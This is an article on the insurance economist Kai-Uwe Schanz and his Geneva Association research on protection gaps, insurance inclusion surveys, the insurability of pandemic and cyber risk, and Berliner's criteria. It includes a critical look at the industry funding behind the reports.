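# Kai-Uwe Schanz: career and insurance research at the Geneva Association

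## Education, career and role at the Geneva Association

Kai-Uwe Schanz is an insurance economist who headed research at the Geneva Association from November 2019 to the end of 2024. The Association is a research body whose members are the chief executives of insurance and reinsurance companies. According to his current official Geneva Association biography, *Kai-Uwe Schanz*, he is now a Senior Advisor to the Association, with the title Director Financial Inclusion, and Managing Director of Purpose for Insurance AG, a Swiss advisory firm. His main reports are about why so many people and businesses lack insurance, which risks private insurers can cover, and how insurers fare when states retreat from open trade.

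### Insurance, pooling and reinsurance

A person who buys insurance pays a small, certain sum, the premium. In return, the insurer pays if a large, uncertain loss occurs. Insurers can do this by pooling risk. They collect premiums from many people and use the money to pay for the losses of a few.

Suppose that 1,000 households each face a 1% chance every year of a fire that costs $100,000. The insurer expects about ten fires, or $1 million in claims, so it must charge each household $1,000 to cover expected claims, plus an amount for administrative costs and profit. In a typical year, the number of fires will differ from ten by about three, or nearly a third. If the pool grows to 100,000 households, expected claims per household stay the same, but the insurer's result becomes much steadier because the typical deviation is only about 32 fires out of an expected 1,000, or 3%.

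This arithmetic depends on the fires being independent. If one event strikes most of the pool in the same week, a larger pool only increases the total losses to be paid. In *The Value of Insurance in a Changing Risk Landscape*, Schanz (2023) applies this point to systemic risks, whose losses hit so many at once that a whole economic system may break down. Pooling spreads the losses of a few people among the many who were spared, but a systemic event leaves too few people unharmed to share the losses.

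Schanz spent his first twelve years in the insurance industry at two reinsurers, companies that take on part of other insurers' risk for a fee. For example, an insurer with most of its customers on one coast might keep the first $50 million of losses from any storm and pay a reinsurer to cover the next $100 million. The reinsurer might pool that storm risk with earthquake risk on another continent, since the two disasters rarely happen in the same year.

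### Education and career before the Association

Schanz holds a master's degree in economics from the University of Konstanz in Germany and a doctorate in economics from the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. His author record in EconBiz, a catalogue of economics literature, links him to a St. Gallen institute for research on foreign trade, economic structure and regions, and includes one title in that institute's publication series. It lists six publications from 1993 to 1995, one from 1998, and then none until 2009. Library catalogues seldom include what economists write inside companies, so he probably wrote more during that gap than the record shows.

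He entered the industry in 1995 as a senior economist at Swiss Re, a large Zurich reinsurer, according to the Geneva Association's *Kai-Uwe Schanz*, a one-page curriculum vitae. He then moved to Hong Kong as the company's first chief economist for the Asia-Pacific region, and later returned to Zurich as Managing Director Global Communications Content. In 2003 Peking University appointed him a Research Fellow for life.

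In 2004 he joined Converium, then one of the world's ten largest reinsurers, as Head of Corporate Development and Communications, a role that included investor relations. The reinsurer SCOR later acquired Converium. In 2007 Schanz co-founded a consultancy, which he co-ran for twelve years. The Geneva Association (2019) said the firm, Dr Schanz, Alms & Company, focused exclusively on insurance and reinsurance. It advised on strategy, business development and communications. From 2016 to 2018 he was also a non-executive board member of Trust International Insurance and Reinsurance Company in Bahrain.

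Economic research was only part of Schanz's career. After returning to Zurich, he worked largely in communications and corporate strategy. When the Association hired him, its managing director, Jad Ariss, cited his background in communications as well as in economics and research. Before 2019, all of his employers and clients were in the insurance industry, which he went on to study, though the Peking fellowship gave him an academic affiliation outside it.

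### What the Geneva Association is

The Geneva Association, founded in 1973, is a non-profit organisation with offices in Zurich. According to its *Who We Are* page, its members fund it, a board of directors governs it, and it can have at most 100 members. Schanz gave the statutory maximum as 90 in *Understanding and addressing global insurance protection gaps*, a talk to the Polish Insurance Association in May 2018. Membership had reached 90 by the time of the Association's *Annual Report 2025*.

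The members' companies are headquartered in 26 countries, manage USD 21 trillion in assets and protect 2.6 billion people. The Geneva Association's *Press releases & news* page gives higher totals of USD 25 trillion and 2.7 billion people. The Association's own staff is small and is listed on a single web page.

All 15 directors on the board in April 2026 were chief executives or chairs of insurers or reinsurers. They included the heads of Allianz, AXA, Generali, MetLife and Swiss Re.

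Besides publishing research reports, the Association has published an academic journal, *The Geneva Papers on Risk and Insurance*, since 1976 and gives an annual prize for doctoral theses. It runs closed meetings for insurance companies' chief economists, investment officers and communications officers, and a yearly conference where insurers meet their regulators. In 2025 its experts briefed 33 organisations that it regards as key stakeholders and took part in 115 outreach activities. In his 2018 talk, Schanz described part of its purpose as research-based "influence and advocacy on behalf of the global insurance industry". That description is franker than the usual label of think tank and is useful context for reading the reports.

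### Posts at the Association

Schanz advised the Association from outside throughout his twelve years at the consultancy, before he joined its staff. In May 2018 he spoke publicly as its Senior Advisor and Research Director about protection gaps, the difference between the cover that would be economically beneficial and the cover people actually buy. He also led the Association's work on socio-economic resilience.

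On 18 November 2019 the Association appointed him Deputy Managing Director and Head of Research & Foresight. He kept the resilience programme, so he managed the whole research portfolio while writing reports of his own, an arrangement he called "the best of both worlds". In the same announcement he said that he wanted the Association's research to "achieve maximum value for the industry". He still held both research roles when he signed the 2023 report as Head of Research & Foresight and Director Socio-economic Resilience.

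While head of research, Schanz was Executive Director of the Global Reinsurance Forum, which represents the chief executives of leading reinsurers that together hold about two-thirds of the world reinsurance market. The Geneva Association calls the Forum an advocacy body, so he directed insurance research and ran a lobby for reinsurers at the same time. His official biography presents the Forum post as part of his role as head of research.

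On 4 December 2024 the Geneva Association (2024) announced that Darren Pain would succeed Schanz as head of its research on 1 January 2025, with the title Director of Research. Pain, an economist, had joined in January 2021 to study liability and also took on cyber risk in 2022. He had earlier worked at the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of Schanz's first employer. Ariss thanked Schanz for building "a solid research framework and team" over five years and wished him well in the next phase of his career.

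Schanz continued to write for the Association. He was sole author of two of the seven research reports it published in 2025, on the fragmenting world economy (January) and financial inclusion in emerging economies (December), and co-author of a third, on longevity (February). He also coordinates the Association's network of chief investment officers. One version of its team page listed him under "Collaborating experts", apart from the main staff, which fits his position as an adviser with his own firm. *Building a better world through insurance* (Schanz, 2025), his address to the Swiss Actuarial Association in Geneva on 30 August 2025, lists him as Senior Advisor to the Geneva Association and as Managing Director and Co-Founder of Purpose for Insurance AG.

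### How the Association produces a report

The acknowledgements of the 2023 report, published for the Association's fiftieth anniversary, list two chief executives as co-sponsors. They were Christian Mumenthaler of Swiss Re, who also chaired the Association at the time, and Markus Riess of the German insurer ERGO.

The working group under the sponsors had 19 members from 18 insurance or reinsurance organisations, including Allianz, AXA, Chubb, Lloyd's and Tokio Marine. Both sponsors' companies had a member in the group. Schanz thanked no regulator, consumer organisation or outside referee.

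Academics supplied much of the report's analysis. Three of the six contributing authors worked at the Institute of Insurance Economics at the University of St. Gallen, where Schanz earned his doctorate, and two at the Risk Center of ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal institute of technology. The sixth, Pieralberto Treccani, was on the Association's staff, and the Geneva Association also credits him and Schanz with a report on inflation. Schanz based the report's framework for describing emerging risks on an unpublished paper by the two ETH researchers, Hélène Schernberg and Aleksandar Jovanović. Schernberg has since joined the Association as a director. Martin Eling, one of the St. Gallen professors, co-wrote two more of the Association's reports in 2025.

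The Association also commissioned a survey of private and business customers in the six largest insurance markets: the United States, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany. It then published the report under its own name. Its recommended citation begins with the Association and puts Schanz after the title, so the report's positions are the institution's as well as his.

### Expertise and independence

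This method has advantages. The working group's members deal with claims, prices and policy exclusions daily, and little of that knowledge reaches university researchers unless companies share it. A survey across six countries is also expensive, and an organisation backed by 90 large companies can pay for one. Much of the report's market data also comes from the industry. For example, Schanz relies on Swiss Re for the finding that non-life premiums (those for property, liability and the like) rose from 3.4% to 4.0% of world output in ten years.

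In the same example, Swiss Re supplied the data, its chief executive co-sponsored the report and chaired the body that published it, and one of its employees sat in the working group. These ties don't make the figure wrong. Premium volumes are easy to check against other sources, and Schanz says where he found them. But apart from academics whom the Association had invited, no one outside the industry had a formal part in deciding what to ask or what to recommend.

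In the annual report for 2025, the Association's chairman, Lee Yuan Siong of the Asian insurer AIA, speaks of the need for "rigorous, independent research". The research is independent in one sense, because with 18 competing organisations involved, no single company can easily slant a report towards its own products. But the competitors have no reason to check the interests they share, such as lighter regulation, larger markets or government help with the worst losses.

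That last interest is directly relevant to the 2023 report, in which Schanz argues that some risks are too large for insurers alone and recommends partnerships in which governments share them. This argument supports a request for public money to back private insurers, although admitting the industry's limits can look candid because it seems to go against the industry's interest. The argument may still be right, and economists with no stake in insurance could reach the same conclusion. But it needs more support from outside the industry than a description of how insurers assess a risk, a subject on which they have the best available knowledge.

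RGA, a life and health reinsurer and member of the Association, recommends the 2023 report in *Emerging Risks Ahead*. The endorsement is not independent, since RGA calls itself a long-standing partner and supporter of the Association, and its employee Matthew Blakely had been in the working group.

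## Who lacks insurance, and why: the reports on protection gaps and financial inclusion

Five years before Schanz became head of research, he and Wang edited *The Global Insurance Protection Gap* (2014) for the Association. In it, they defined underinsurance as buying less cover than would be economically beneficial.

### Two definitions of a gap

In his 2018 report, *Understanding and Addressing Global Insurance Protection Gaps*, Schanz called this shortfall the insurance protection gap. He distinguished it from a broader measure, the risk protection gap, which is total losses minus insured losses. Calculating the insurance protection gap requires deciding how much insurance people ought to have, and Schanz called the result hard to measure and subjective. Most published figures, including his own, therefore show the risk protection gap, which can be calculated from loss data alone.

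Natural catastrophes caused about USD 270 billion of losses in 2022, of which insurers and reinsurers covered about USD 120 billion, according to Munich Re figures in Intelligent Insurer's *Re/insurers hit hard by 'significantly above average' losses in 2022*. That leaves a risk protection gap of USD 150 billion. Dixon (2024), in *The role of insurance supervisors in building societal resilience*, gives the same gap from slightly different data, with 45% of USD 275 billion insured.

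Some of that USD 150 billion would not have been worth insuring. Because premiums include the insurer's costs and profit, customers on average get back less than they pay. That is worth accepting to protect against the loss of a house, but not against small losses. Suppose a household has a 10% chance each year of USD 500 of storm damage to a fence. Insurance might cost USD 75 a year and pay back USD 50 on average, so a household that can afford the repair does better without it. If a third of the uninsured losses in 2022 were of this kind, the insurance protection gap would be USD 100 billion. Loss data alone are not enough to estimate that fraction.

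The figures also depend on whether government insurance is counted. Hurricane Ian caused about USD 100 billion of the 2022 losses. Munich Re put the insured part at USD 60 billion, excluding the US government's flood insurance programme, which covered some of the remaining USD 40 billion.

Schanz later narrowed the definition to insurance that is both beneficial and feasible, which excludes risks that private insurers cannot take on at a workable price. He also acknowledged that the risk protection gap "tends to overstate the potential role of insurance".

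### The estimates in 2018 and 2025

The 2018 report has estimates for four risks. Schanz showed newer estimates for those four and a fifth in his August 2025 talk to Swiss actuaries.

| Risk | Schanz, 2018 | Schanz, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural catastrophes | About 70% of losses uninsured, or 0.2% of world GDP | About USD 0.2 trillion a year, two-thirds of losses |
| Cyber incidents | About USD 0.4 trillion of losses a year, nearly all uninsured | About USD 1 trillion a year, 99% of losses |
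| Health | Out-of-pocket spending of about 2% of GDP | About USD 0.8 trillion a year of financially stressful out-of-pocket spending |
| Pensions | USD 41 trillion in accumulated savings shortfall | About USD 1 trillion a year in missing savings |
| Death of the main earner | No estimate | About USD 0.3 trillion a year in lost household income |

The two estimates of the pension gap, USD 41 trillion and, seven years later, USD 1 trillion, measure different things, so the gap did not shrink by USD 40 trillion. The older figure is the total amount people would need today to retire on 70% of their former income, minus their savings and what state pensions will pay. If state pensions are not counted, it exceeds USD 100 trillion. The newer figure is the extra amount people would have to save each year to retire on 65% of their former income.

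The health figures are also hard to compare, because the measure changed. In 2018 Schanz used all out-of-pocket spending, which was 2% of world output, or well over USD 1 trillion, and called it a very rough indicator. That total includes small fees that patients pay without difficulty. The 2025 figure includes only spending that strains a household's finances, which is closer to what a protection gap should mean. In May 2018 Schanz told the Polish insurers that the health gap was a multiple of the catastrophe and cyber gaps, but by 2025 the cyber gap was larger than the health gap, partly because of the change of measure.

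Data on cyber losses are poor because companies often have no duty to disclose attacks and good reasons to keep quiet. Schanz compared losses of about USD 400 billion with premiums of USD 3 to 3.5 billion and concluded that insurers covered almost none of the damage. That conclusion would hold even if the loss estimate were far off. The growth of the gap since then is less certain, because better counting could account for part of it.

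Even for natural catastrophes, the best-documented risk, the trend in the protection gap depends on the database used. Schanz and Wang used Swiss Re data and reported that the gap had widened over 40 years, from 0.02% to 0.13% of world GDP. Four years later, Schanz used Munich Re data and reported that it had narrowed over 30 years, from 0.3% to 0.2%. He found that almost all of the improvement was in richer countries, while more than 95% of losses in low-income and lower-middle-income countries remained uninsured. This large difference between richer and poorer countries matters more than the disputed global trend. In his Polish talk, Schanz said that insurance protection gaps "defy an accurate quantification", but headline totals are usually presented without that caution.

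### Causes and remedies by country income

Schanz divides the causes of underinsurance into those that keep people from buying insurance and those that keep insurers from selling it. He expects their importance to change as countries grow richer.

On the demand side, Schanz considers affordability an obstacle mainly in developing and emerging markets. Distrust also matters most there, because customers cannot force an insurer to pay a valid claim where courts are weak. Poor financial literacy reduces demand even in richer countries. In the most advanced markets, he gives more weight to how appealing the product is and how easy it is to buy. Behavioural biases affect demand everywhere, and his example is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. People see the premium as a certain loss now and the payout as a distant possibility.

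On the supply side, small policies are expensive to sell and administer, and customers often know more about their own risks than the insurer does. Suppose half the applicants for a health policy expect medical bills of USD 500 a year and half expect USD 1,500, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. It must charge at least the average, USD 1,000. Many of the healthier applicants will refuse to pay that, so the average bill among the remaining customers rises and the insurer must raise the premium towards USD 1,500. Economists call this adverse selection. Insurers also face moral hazard, meaning that people may take less care once someone else bears the cost. Some risks are too hard to insure whatever a country's income.

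Schanz recommends compulsory insurance as one way for governments to build large pools. It stops adverse selection because healthier customers cannot leave. In developing markets he wants governments to take a strong guiding role, although their budgets are limited. In advanced economies he sees less need for heavy government involvement, apart from backing risks that private insurers cannot carry. He also recommends building codes, which reduce losses, and digital sales, which reduce insurers' costs.

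Compulsory insurance applies both to people who are uninsured because of a market failure and to people who have sensibly decided that they don't need the cover. The gap figures don't show this drawback. To tell the two groups apart, researchers need to know who lacks insurance and why.

### Inclusion gaps in rich countries

Insurers publish their premium income but rarely how many people they cover, let alone those people's ages or incomes. The Association therefore commissioned a survey of more than 28,000 household financial decision-makers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States in the second quarter of 2024. In *Inclusive Insurance in Advanced Economies*, Schanz (2024) used the survey to measure inclusion gaps, which are the differences between the average level of cover in a population and the level in particular groups, such as migrants.

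The survey covered ten types of voluntary insurance, from home and life insurance to cover for pets and mobile phones. It left out policies that the law requires or employers provide. On average, 85.3% of respondents had at least one of the ten.

| Group | Share with at least one policy | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 90.1% | +4.8 points |
| Self-employed | 87.1% | +1.8 points |
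| Chronically ill | 87.0% | +1.7 points |
| Immigrants | 79.6% | −5.7 points |
| Gen Z (aged 18 to 26) | 65.8% | −19.5 points |
| Low income (poorest quarter) | 52.1% | −33.2 points |

By this measure, only three of the six groups have an inclusion gap. Across countries, the insured share ranged from 78% in the United States to 92% in France. Among low-income respondents, it reached 70% in Britain, which Schanz attributes to cheap, flexible products in a competitive market. Among young adults, it was lowest in Japan, at 59%, perhaps because many live with their parents.

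The measure is crude because it counts people as insured if they have any policy at all, even if it only covers a pet. The figure for the chronically ill is less reassuring than it looks because it doesn't measure whether they can buy health or life insurance, where their illness is most likely to lead to a refusal or a high price. Home and motor policies are the most common types, so part of the low-income gap exists because people with low incomes are less likely to own a house or car. Schanz also notes that a survey by LIMRA, a life insurance research group, found much higher life insurance ownership in the United States than his own survey did.

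### Price, distrust or a reasonable choice

Respondents to the survey gave their reasons for having no insurance or not buying more. The most common reason was that they could not afford it (41%), followed by doubts that the benefits justified the price (24%) and a lack of time or willingness to research products (20%). Distrust of insurers ranked fourth, although nearly 20% of respondents in France and Spain mentioned it.

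Schanz groups the barriers under availability, accessibility, affordability and awareness. Trust is not one of these headings and ranked only fourth in the survey, but he puts it first among his remedies. One defence is that distrust can lead people to give other answers, since a customer who doubts that the insurer will pay claims will also think the price too high for the benefit. In an earlier Association survey of 7,000 people in mature markets, covered by Asia Insurance Post, half of the respondents said that more trust would lead them to buy more insurance. But people can easily say this without acting on it, and few would say that more trust would make them buy less.

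Questions about need have the same weakness. Among the 15% of respondents without any of the ten policies, 29% said they needed insurance, and many others were unsure. Those who said they needed it make up only about 4% of the whole sample, but about 12% of Gen Z respondents, who are far more likely to be uninsured. The question also didn't include a price. Someone may want private health insurance and still refuse every policy an insurer could profitably sell. Insurers can use these answers to decide where to look for customers, but the answers are weak evidence of how many people would buy.

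Schanz also cites evidence from actual purchases, which is more informative. Research in advanced economies suggests that a 10% rise in price reduces demand for insurance by only 2% to 4%. If cuts have a similar effect, a 25% price cut would raise demand by 5% to 10%, far less than the 41% who cite affordability might suggest. Poor households respond more strongly to price. Finkelstein and colleagues found that take-up among low-income adults in Massachusetts dropped by about 25% as health insurance subsidies declined. Cai and colleagues found that subsidies also raised later purchases, because people who had seen insurance pay out were more willing to buy it again.

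People also seem to misjudge risk. Demand for insurance rises after a natural disaster, then falls as memories fade, although the danger remains. This supports Schanz's case for financial education better than the link between financial literacy and insurance ownership does, since financially literate people also tend to have more money and more to insure.

Low coverage is sometimes reasonable. In four of the seven countries, only 1% to 4% of people over 65 had income protection, the lowest ownership rate for any group and product. Most people that age have no wage to protect. Only 18% of British respondents had private health insurance, which Schanz links to free care from the National Health Service. In Germany, 73% of older people with insurance said they needed no more.

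Price is the best-supported explanation for why the poorest households lack insurance, with evidence from both the survey and the subsidy studies. There is less evidence that distrust is a separate cause in rich countries. Among better-off households, much of the apparent gap may reflect sensible decisions to bear losses themselves or rely on the state.

If price is the main obstacle for the poor, someone else has to pay part of their premiums. Schanz opposes rules that make insurers charge everyone the same, because low-risk customers may leave. He prefers subsidies tied to safety measures, such as reinforcing a house against storms. Hato Schmeiser, a St. Gallen professor quoted in the report, adds that equal pricing can make poor, healthy customers subsidise rich, sick ones. But risk-based prices can exclude the people inclusive insurance should reach, and Schanz accepts that better data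 could make premiums prohibitive for high-risk people. Subsidies can resolve this conflict, but only if governments are willing to fund them.

### Emerging economies

The following year, the Association commissioned a similar survey of about 1,000 people aged 18 to 65 in each of seven emerging economies (Brazil, China, India, Mexico, Morocco, South Africa and Türkiye). Schanz (2025) reports the results in *Insurance as a Core Element of Financial Inclusion in Emerging Economies*.

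Medical costs were the leading financial worry everywhere except South Africa, where many people feared outliving their savings. The worry is well founded, since patients pay more than 40% of health spending out of pocket in lower-middle-income countries, which include India and Morocco, and about 35% in upper-middle-income countries, which include the other five. But people can fear medical bills without wanting private insurance in particular. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Health protection gaps in emerging markets*, Schanz cites "a broad consensus" that private health insurance is better than out-of-pocket spending, a comparison that leaves out tax-funded care.

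About 75% of respondents in China and 70% in India had some insurance, the highest shares in the survey. In South Africa the share was below 60%, according to Insurance News' *Affordable cover 'crucial to tackling inequality'*. These shares are far above those in World Bank data, which show that 23% of adults in 141 low- and middle-income economies make payments to an insurer, or 11% if China is left out.

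The survey was online, which helps to explain the difference. Schanz warns that such surveys over-represent richer, better-educated and urban people. Public programmes also help to explain it, because they cover many people who pay little or nothing themselves. India's heavily subsidised PMJAY scheme, for example, offers nearly 550 million people hospital cover of about USD 6,000 per family.

The online sample matters most for the report's claim about access. Most uninsured respondents believed that they could get insurance if they wanted it. In the Geneva Association's press release *As medical costs top financial worries in emerging markets* (2025), Schanz concluded that the challenge is "not access, but affordability, product relevance, and trust". But people without an internet connection, who probably have the most trouble reaching an insurer, could not take part. Respondents also reported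 only what they believed, and some might have been refused if they had applied. Trust is also missing from the published reasons for not owning insurance, which the chart in Schanz's summary lists as cost, insufficient knowledge, low priority and lack of relevance.

Cost was the main reason for lacking health or life insurance in all seven countries except China, where more people mentioned knowledge and priorities. China is the richest of the seven, so Schanz suggests that such obstacles may begin to outweigh cost as economies develop. This doesn't fit his survey of seven rich countries, where affordability was the main reason in six.

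Another reason to stay uninsured may be that households can expect to get back less than they pay. Insurers and other practitioners told Schanz that they aim to pay out 60% to 80% of premiums in claims, so a household that pays USD 10 would get back USD 6 to 8 on average. That may be worthwhile against a hospital bill that would force the family to sell its land, but for smaller losses, a poor family could reasonably keep the money for food or savings.

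### From inclusion to development

Schanz describes four ways access to financial services could help a country develop. People with safe accounts save more, and banks can lend those savings to businesses. Entrepreneurs who can borrow and insure themselves start more firms. Poor households that can absorb a shock keep their children in school and avoid falling deeper into poverty. Banks with many small depositors and borrowers are less exposed to the failure of a few large ones.

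Each route is plausible, but the studies he describes are mainly about banking, saving and credit. Saha and Qin, for example, compared 156 countries between 2004 and 2019 and linked wider use of banking services to lower poverty. Growth also creates customers for banks, so causation could run in either direction, and good government could both widen the use of banks and reduce poverty. Burgess and Pande's study of rural bank expansion in India is stronger evidence because it follows a change in access within one country, but it also concerns banks rather than insurance.

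Savings build up slowly, and a loan has to be repaid even after a bad harvest, whereas an insurance payout arrives when the household needs it and creates no debt. Schanz reasons that insured families can keep their savings and productive assets, and take worthwhile risks such as investing in a business. His reasoning holds if the policy covers the loss the family suffers and the insurer pays promptly.

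In the report's main commercial example, AXA and a local microfinance bank in Colombia insure more than 600,000 small business owners by bundling the cover with loans. AXA, which supplied the case study, reports that over 65% of microborrowers were getting insurance for the first time and that 74% of customers were satisfied. Bundling can clearly spread insurance quickly, but these figures don't measure whether the cover promotes development. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar borrowers with and without it after an illness or a death, and see whose businesses survived.

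## Which risks can be insured: pandemics, cyberattacks and other emerging risks

Some protection gaps exist because insurers won't sell cover at a price that customers would pay. The 2020 lockdowns exposed a very large one. Many firms had business interruption insurance, which replaces income lost when a firm cannot operate, but most such policies pay only after physical damage, such as from a factory fire.

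*An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk* (Schanz, Eling and colleagues, 2020) explained why insurers had left lockdowns out of their cover. Schanz was the lead author, and the St. Gallen professors Eling, Schmeiser and Alexander Braun helped to shape the chapter on insurability. The chief executives of Allianz and AIG, which both sell commercial insurance, sponsored the report. At the time, estimates of the industry's losses allowed for claims that courts might force insurers to pay. The statement that insurers "never intended to cover" lockdowns therefore suited the sponsors, but readers can check the report's arithmetic.

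### Why insurers cannot pool lockdown losses

The World Bank expected the world economy to shrink by 5.2% in 2020, a loss of more than USD 4.5 trillion. Insurers collect at most USD 30 billion a year in premiums for business interruption, so they would need 150 years of premiums to cover that loss. Even if they used all their property and casualty premiums, USD 1.6 trillion a year, they would need almost three years and have nothing left for damaged homes or injured workers. Schanz and colleagues expected insurers to pay USD 20 to 40 billion, less than 1% of the expected loss.

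The 150-year figure proves little. Lost output is, by the report's own account, only a rough proxy for business losses, and customers were paying those premiums to insure against fires, not lockdowns. According to the report, industry experts expect a major pandemic every 30 to 40 years. Businesses might be able to afford USD 4.5 trillion spread over that period, since it comes to between USD 110 and 150 billion a year, less than a tenth of property and casualty premiums.

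The bigger obstacle is the capital that insurers must hold before the loss happens. Suppose there are 10,000 policies with the same 1% chance of a USD 100,000 loss as in the earlier fire example, so the expected loss is again USD 1,000 per policy. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss, which measures how far it typically strays from USD 1,000, is about USD 100. It rises to about USD 2,230, more than twice the expected loss, if the losses have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, a slight tendency to happen together.

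For *n* policies, each with standard deviation *s* and pairwise correlation *r*, the standard deviation of the average loss is *s* × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *r*). Here *s* is about USD 9,950. As the pool grows, 1/*n* shrinks towards zero and the standard deviation approaches *s* × √*r*. With a million policies, it falls to USD 10 if losses are independent, but only to about USD 2,230 if they are correlated.

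In the extreme case, every policy has a loss in the same year, and the insurer needs nearly USD 100,000 of capital for each one. If investors want an 8% annual return on that capital, each customer must pay about USD 8,000 a year on top of the USD 1,000 expected loss. Few would buy a policy at that price. The report puts the total capital of the world's property and casualty insurers at about USD 1.6 trillion, which a global lockdown would exhaust within months.

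The cost of a pandemic also depends on when governments close businesses, which ones they close and how long they wait before reopening them. Insurers cannot predict these decisions and had no past data on them. Schanz and colleagues, crediting Guillaume Ominetti of the reinsurer SCOR, add that governments might order lockdowns more readily if private insurers paid for them. This moral hazard argument is weaker, since a government that closes its economy still loses tax revenue and has to answer to voters.

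Other disasters are more local than pandemics, so reinsurers can spread the losses. Insurers covered USD 76 billion of the USD 164 billion loss from Hurricane Katrina, and half of the USD 80 billion loss from the attacks of 11 September 2001. The report compares pandemics to wars, which most policies exclude. In the Geneva Association press release *In the Pandemic, Insurers Can Absorb Customer Life and Health Claims*, Schanz said that pandemic business losses "are not diversifiable".

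### Why deaths and illness are easier to insure

Life insurance policies generally don't exclude pandemics. Insurers can set prices using epidemiologists' long records of deaths from past outbreaks. People with individual life policies are also healthier than average, because insurers check their health before accepting them. When more people die, insurers pay out less on annuities, which provide an income for life.

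Losses from lockdowns differ from losses from pandemic deaths mainly in the share of customers affected. A lockdown can stop most businesses at once, but even a severe pandemic kills only a small fraction of policyholders. The industry's standard scenario assumes 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000 people. About 500,000 Americans would die, and US life insurers would lose about USD 15 billion, or 3% of their capital. A repeat of the 1918 influenza, with 1.9 million American deaths, would cost them about a quarter of their surplus, the capital they hold above their liabilities. About 4.3 million deaths would cost them half of it.

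The number of hospital beds limits health insurers' costs. In many countries, patients also postponed other treatment in 2020, which saved insurers more than COVID-19 cost them. Schanz and colleagues limit their reassuring conclusion to pandemics about as deadly as COVID-19.

### Who should pay for the next lockdown

In the sequel, Schanz, Jarzabkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Public-Private Solutions to Pandemic Risk*, compared ways for governments to share the cost of lockdowns. Paula Jarzabkowski, a professor of strategic management at City, University of London, led the academic team. The report considers four options:

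- The government sells insurance directly and private insurers administer it.
- Private insurers sell the cover and the government reinsures them.
- The government runs a compulsory social insurance scheme.
- The government pays relief after the event, as most did in 2020.

The authors judge these options against seven goals, including broad coverage, limited public cost and incentives to reduce risk. They find a solid economic case for each of the first three options, but call relief after the event "probably the least effective approach" because it does not encourage preparation.

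Relief is also the only option that gives insurers no role. The authors' argument against it would be stronger if businesses could do more to reduce the risk. A restaurant can plan for takeaway orders, but it cannot make a lockdown less likely. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare how quickly and cheaply each type of scheme gets money to the firms that need it.

The case for some government role is stronger. The world's bonds and shares are worth about USD 175 trillion, compared with USD 2 trillion of capital at non-life insurers, so investors could in principle carry pandemic risk. But a pandemic also depresses financial markets, so investors would lose money on contracts covering that risk just as their other investments fell. Governments can borrow during the crisis and repay the debt over many years through taxes.

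### A map of new risks

In the 2023 report, Schanz extended the question from pandemics to emerging risks in general. The report's framework, by Schernberg and Jovanović of ETH Zurich, divides a risk into sources, events and consequences. A fourth element, the driver, makes the event more likely or the consequences worse without causing the risk. For example, urbanisation is a driver of heatwave risk because buildings and roads trap heat, so heatwaves do more harm as more people move to cities.

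The framework also sorts the features of emerging risks into ten types under four headings: new risks, changes in existing risks, gaps in knowledge and weak governance. The report notes that the types may overlap. They are useful prompts for thinking about a risk but play little part in the later judgements about what insurers can cover.

Braun and Eling supplied the research on particular risks. The report maps risks by how systemic and how intangible they are. An intangible risk threatens something without physical form, such as data or reputation. Home insurance ranks low on both, because houses are physical and most losses occur separately. Climate change is systemic but largely tangible. Reputational damage is intangible but usually limited to one company or industry. Business interruption in a pandemic is both systemic and intangible, since a lockdown can stop a firm's income without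 damaging anything it owns.

Ordinary data breaches are frequent, fairly small and usually not systemic. But many firms depend on the same few technology providers, such as AWS and Azure, so one software flaw could hit thousands of them at once. Firms also have more intangible assets to lose. Between 1975 and 2018, the intangible share of assets rose from 17% to 84% at the large American companies in the S&P 500, though it is only about 15% at listed Chinese companies.

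### Berliner's nine criteria

To judge whether insurers can cover a risk, both the 2020 and 2023 reports use nine criteria that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Five are actuarial:

- Losses should be random and independent.
- The largest possible loss should not ruin the insurer.
- The average loss should be moderate and predictable.
- There should be many separate policyholders.
- Neither side should know much more about the risk than the other.

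Two criteria concern the market. The premium must cover the insurer's costs and still be affordable, and the policy must be worth buying despite its limits on cover. The last two are societal and require the cover to be consistent with public policy and the law.

In 2023, the St. Gallen institute and the Association applied the criteria to six risks. In this table, "high" means highly problematic, "possible" means potentially problematic and "low" means unproblematic.

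| Criterion | Climate change | Food and water shortages | Cyberattacks on infrastructure | Loss of reputation | Socio-political instability | Common cyber risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness and independence | High | High | High | Possible | High | High |
| Maximum possible loss | High | High | High | Possible | High | Low |
| Average loss | High | High | Possible | Low | Possible | Low |
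| Number of independent policyholders | Possible | Possible | Possible | Low | Possible | Low |
| Unequal information | Low | Possible | Possible | High | Low | Possible |
| Premiums | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Cover limits | High | High | High | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Public policy | Low | Low | Low | Low | Possible | Low |
| Legal restrictions | Possible | Possible | Low | Low | Possible | Low |

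Climate change and food and water shortages score worst, with four "high" ratings each. The two types of cyber risk differ mainly in scale. The average data breach costs a firm about USD 4.3 million, which an insurer can easily absorb. An attack on critical infrastructure could cost far more. In a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's, an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy USD 3.5 trillion over five years.

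According to the 2020 report, a risk is uninsurable if it fails even one criterion, and pandemic business interruption fails six. Every risk in the 2023 table has at least one "high" rating. If that counts as a failure, none of them is insurable, yet insurers sell cover for storms and data breaches. Under a more practical test in the 2020 report, a risk is insurable if an insurer and a customer can agree on the cover and its price. The ratings make more sense as reasons for high prices and strict limits than as a way to separate insurable from uninsurable risks.

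The ratings are also expert judgements without numerical thresholds, and some are hard to reconcile. Common cyber risks rate "high" for a lack of independence, but "low" on the criterion of having enough independent policyholders. Loss of reputation rates "low" for average loss, although Schanz says the difficulty of predicting and measuring that loss is one of the biggest obstacles to insuring it.

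In August 2025, Schanz showed the Swiss actuaries a newer table whose symbols have different meanings from those in the 2023 table. A triangle meant "highly problematic" in 2023 but "potentially problematic" in 2025, and a circle changed from "unproblematic" to "highly problematic". Climate risk's rating for randomness and independence therefore improved from highly to potentially problematic, although both tables show a triangle. On premiums, attacks on critical infrastructure went from potentially to highly problematic. Common cyber risks and loss of reputation kept their ratings on both criteria.

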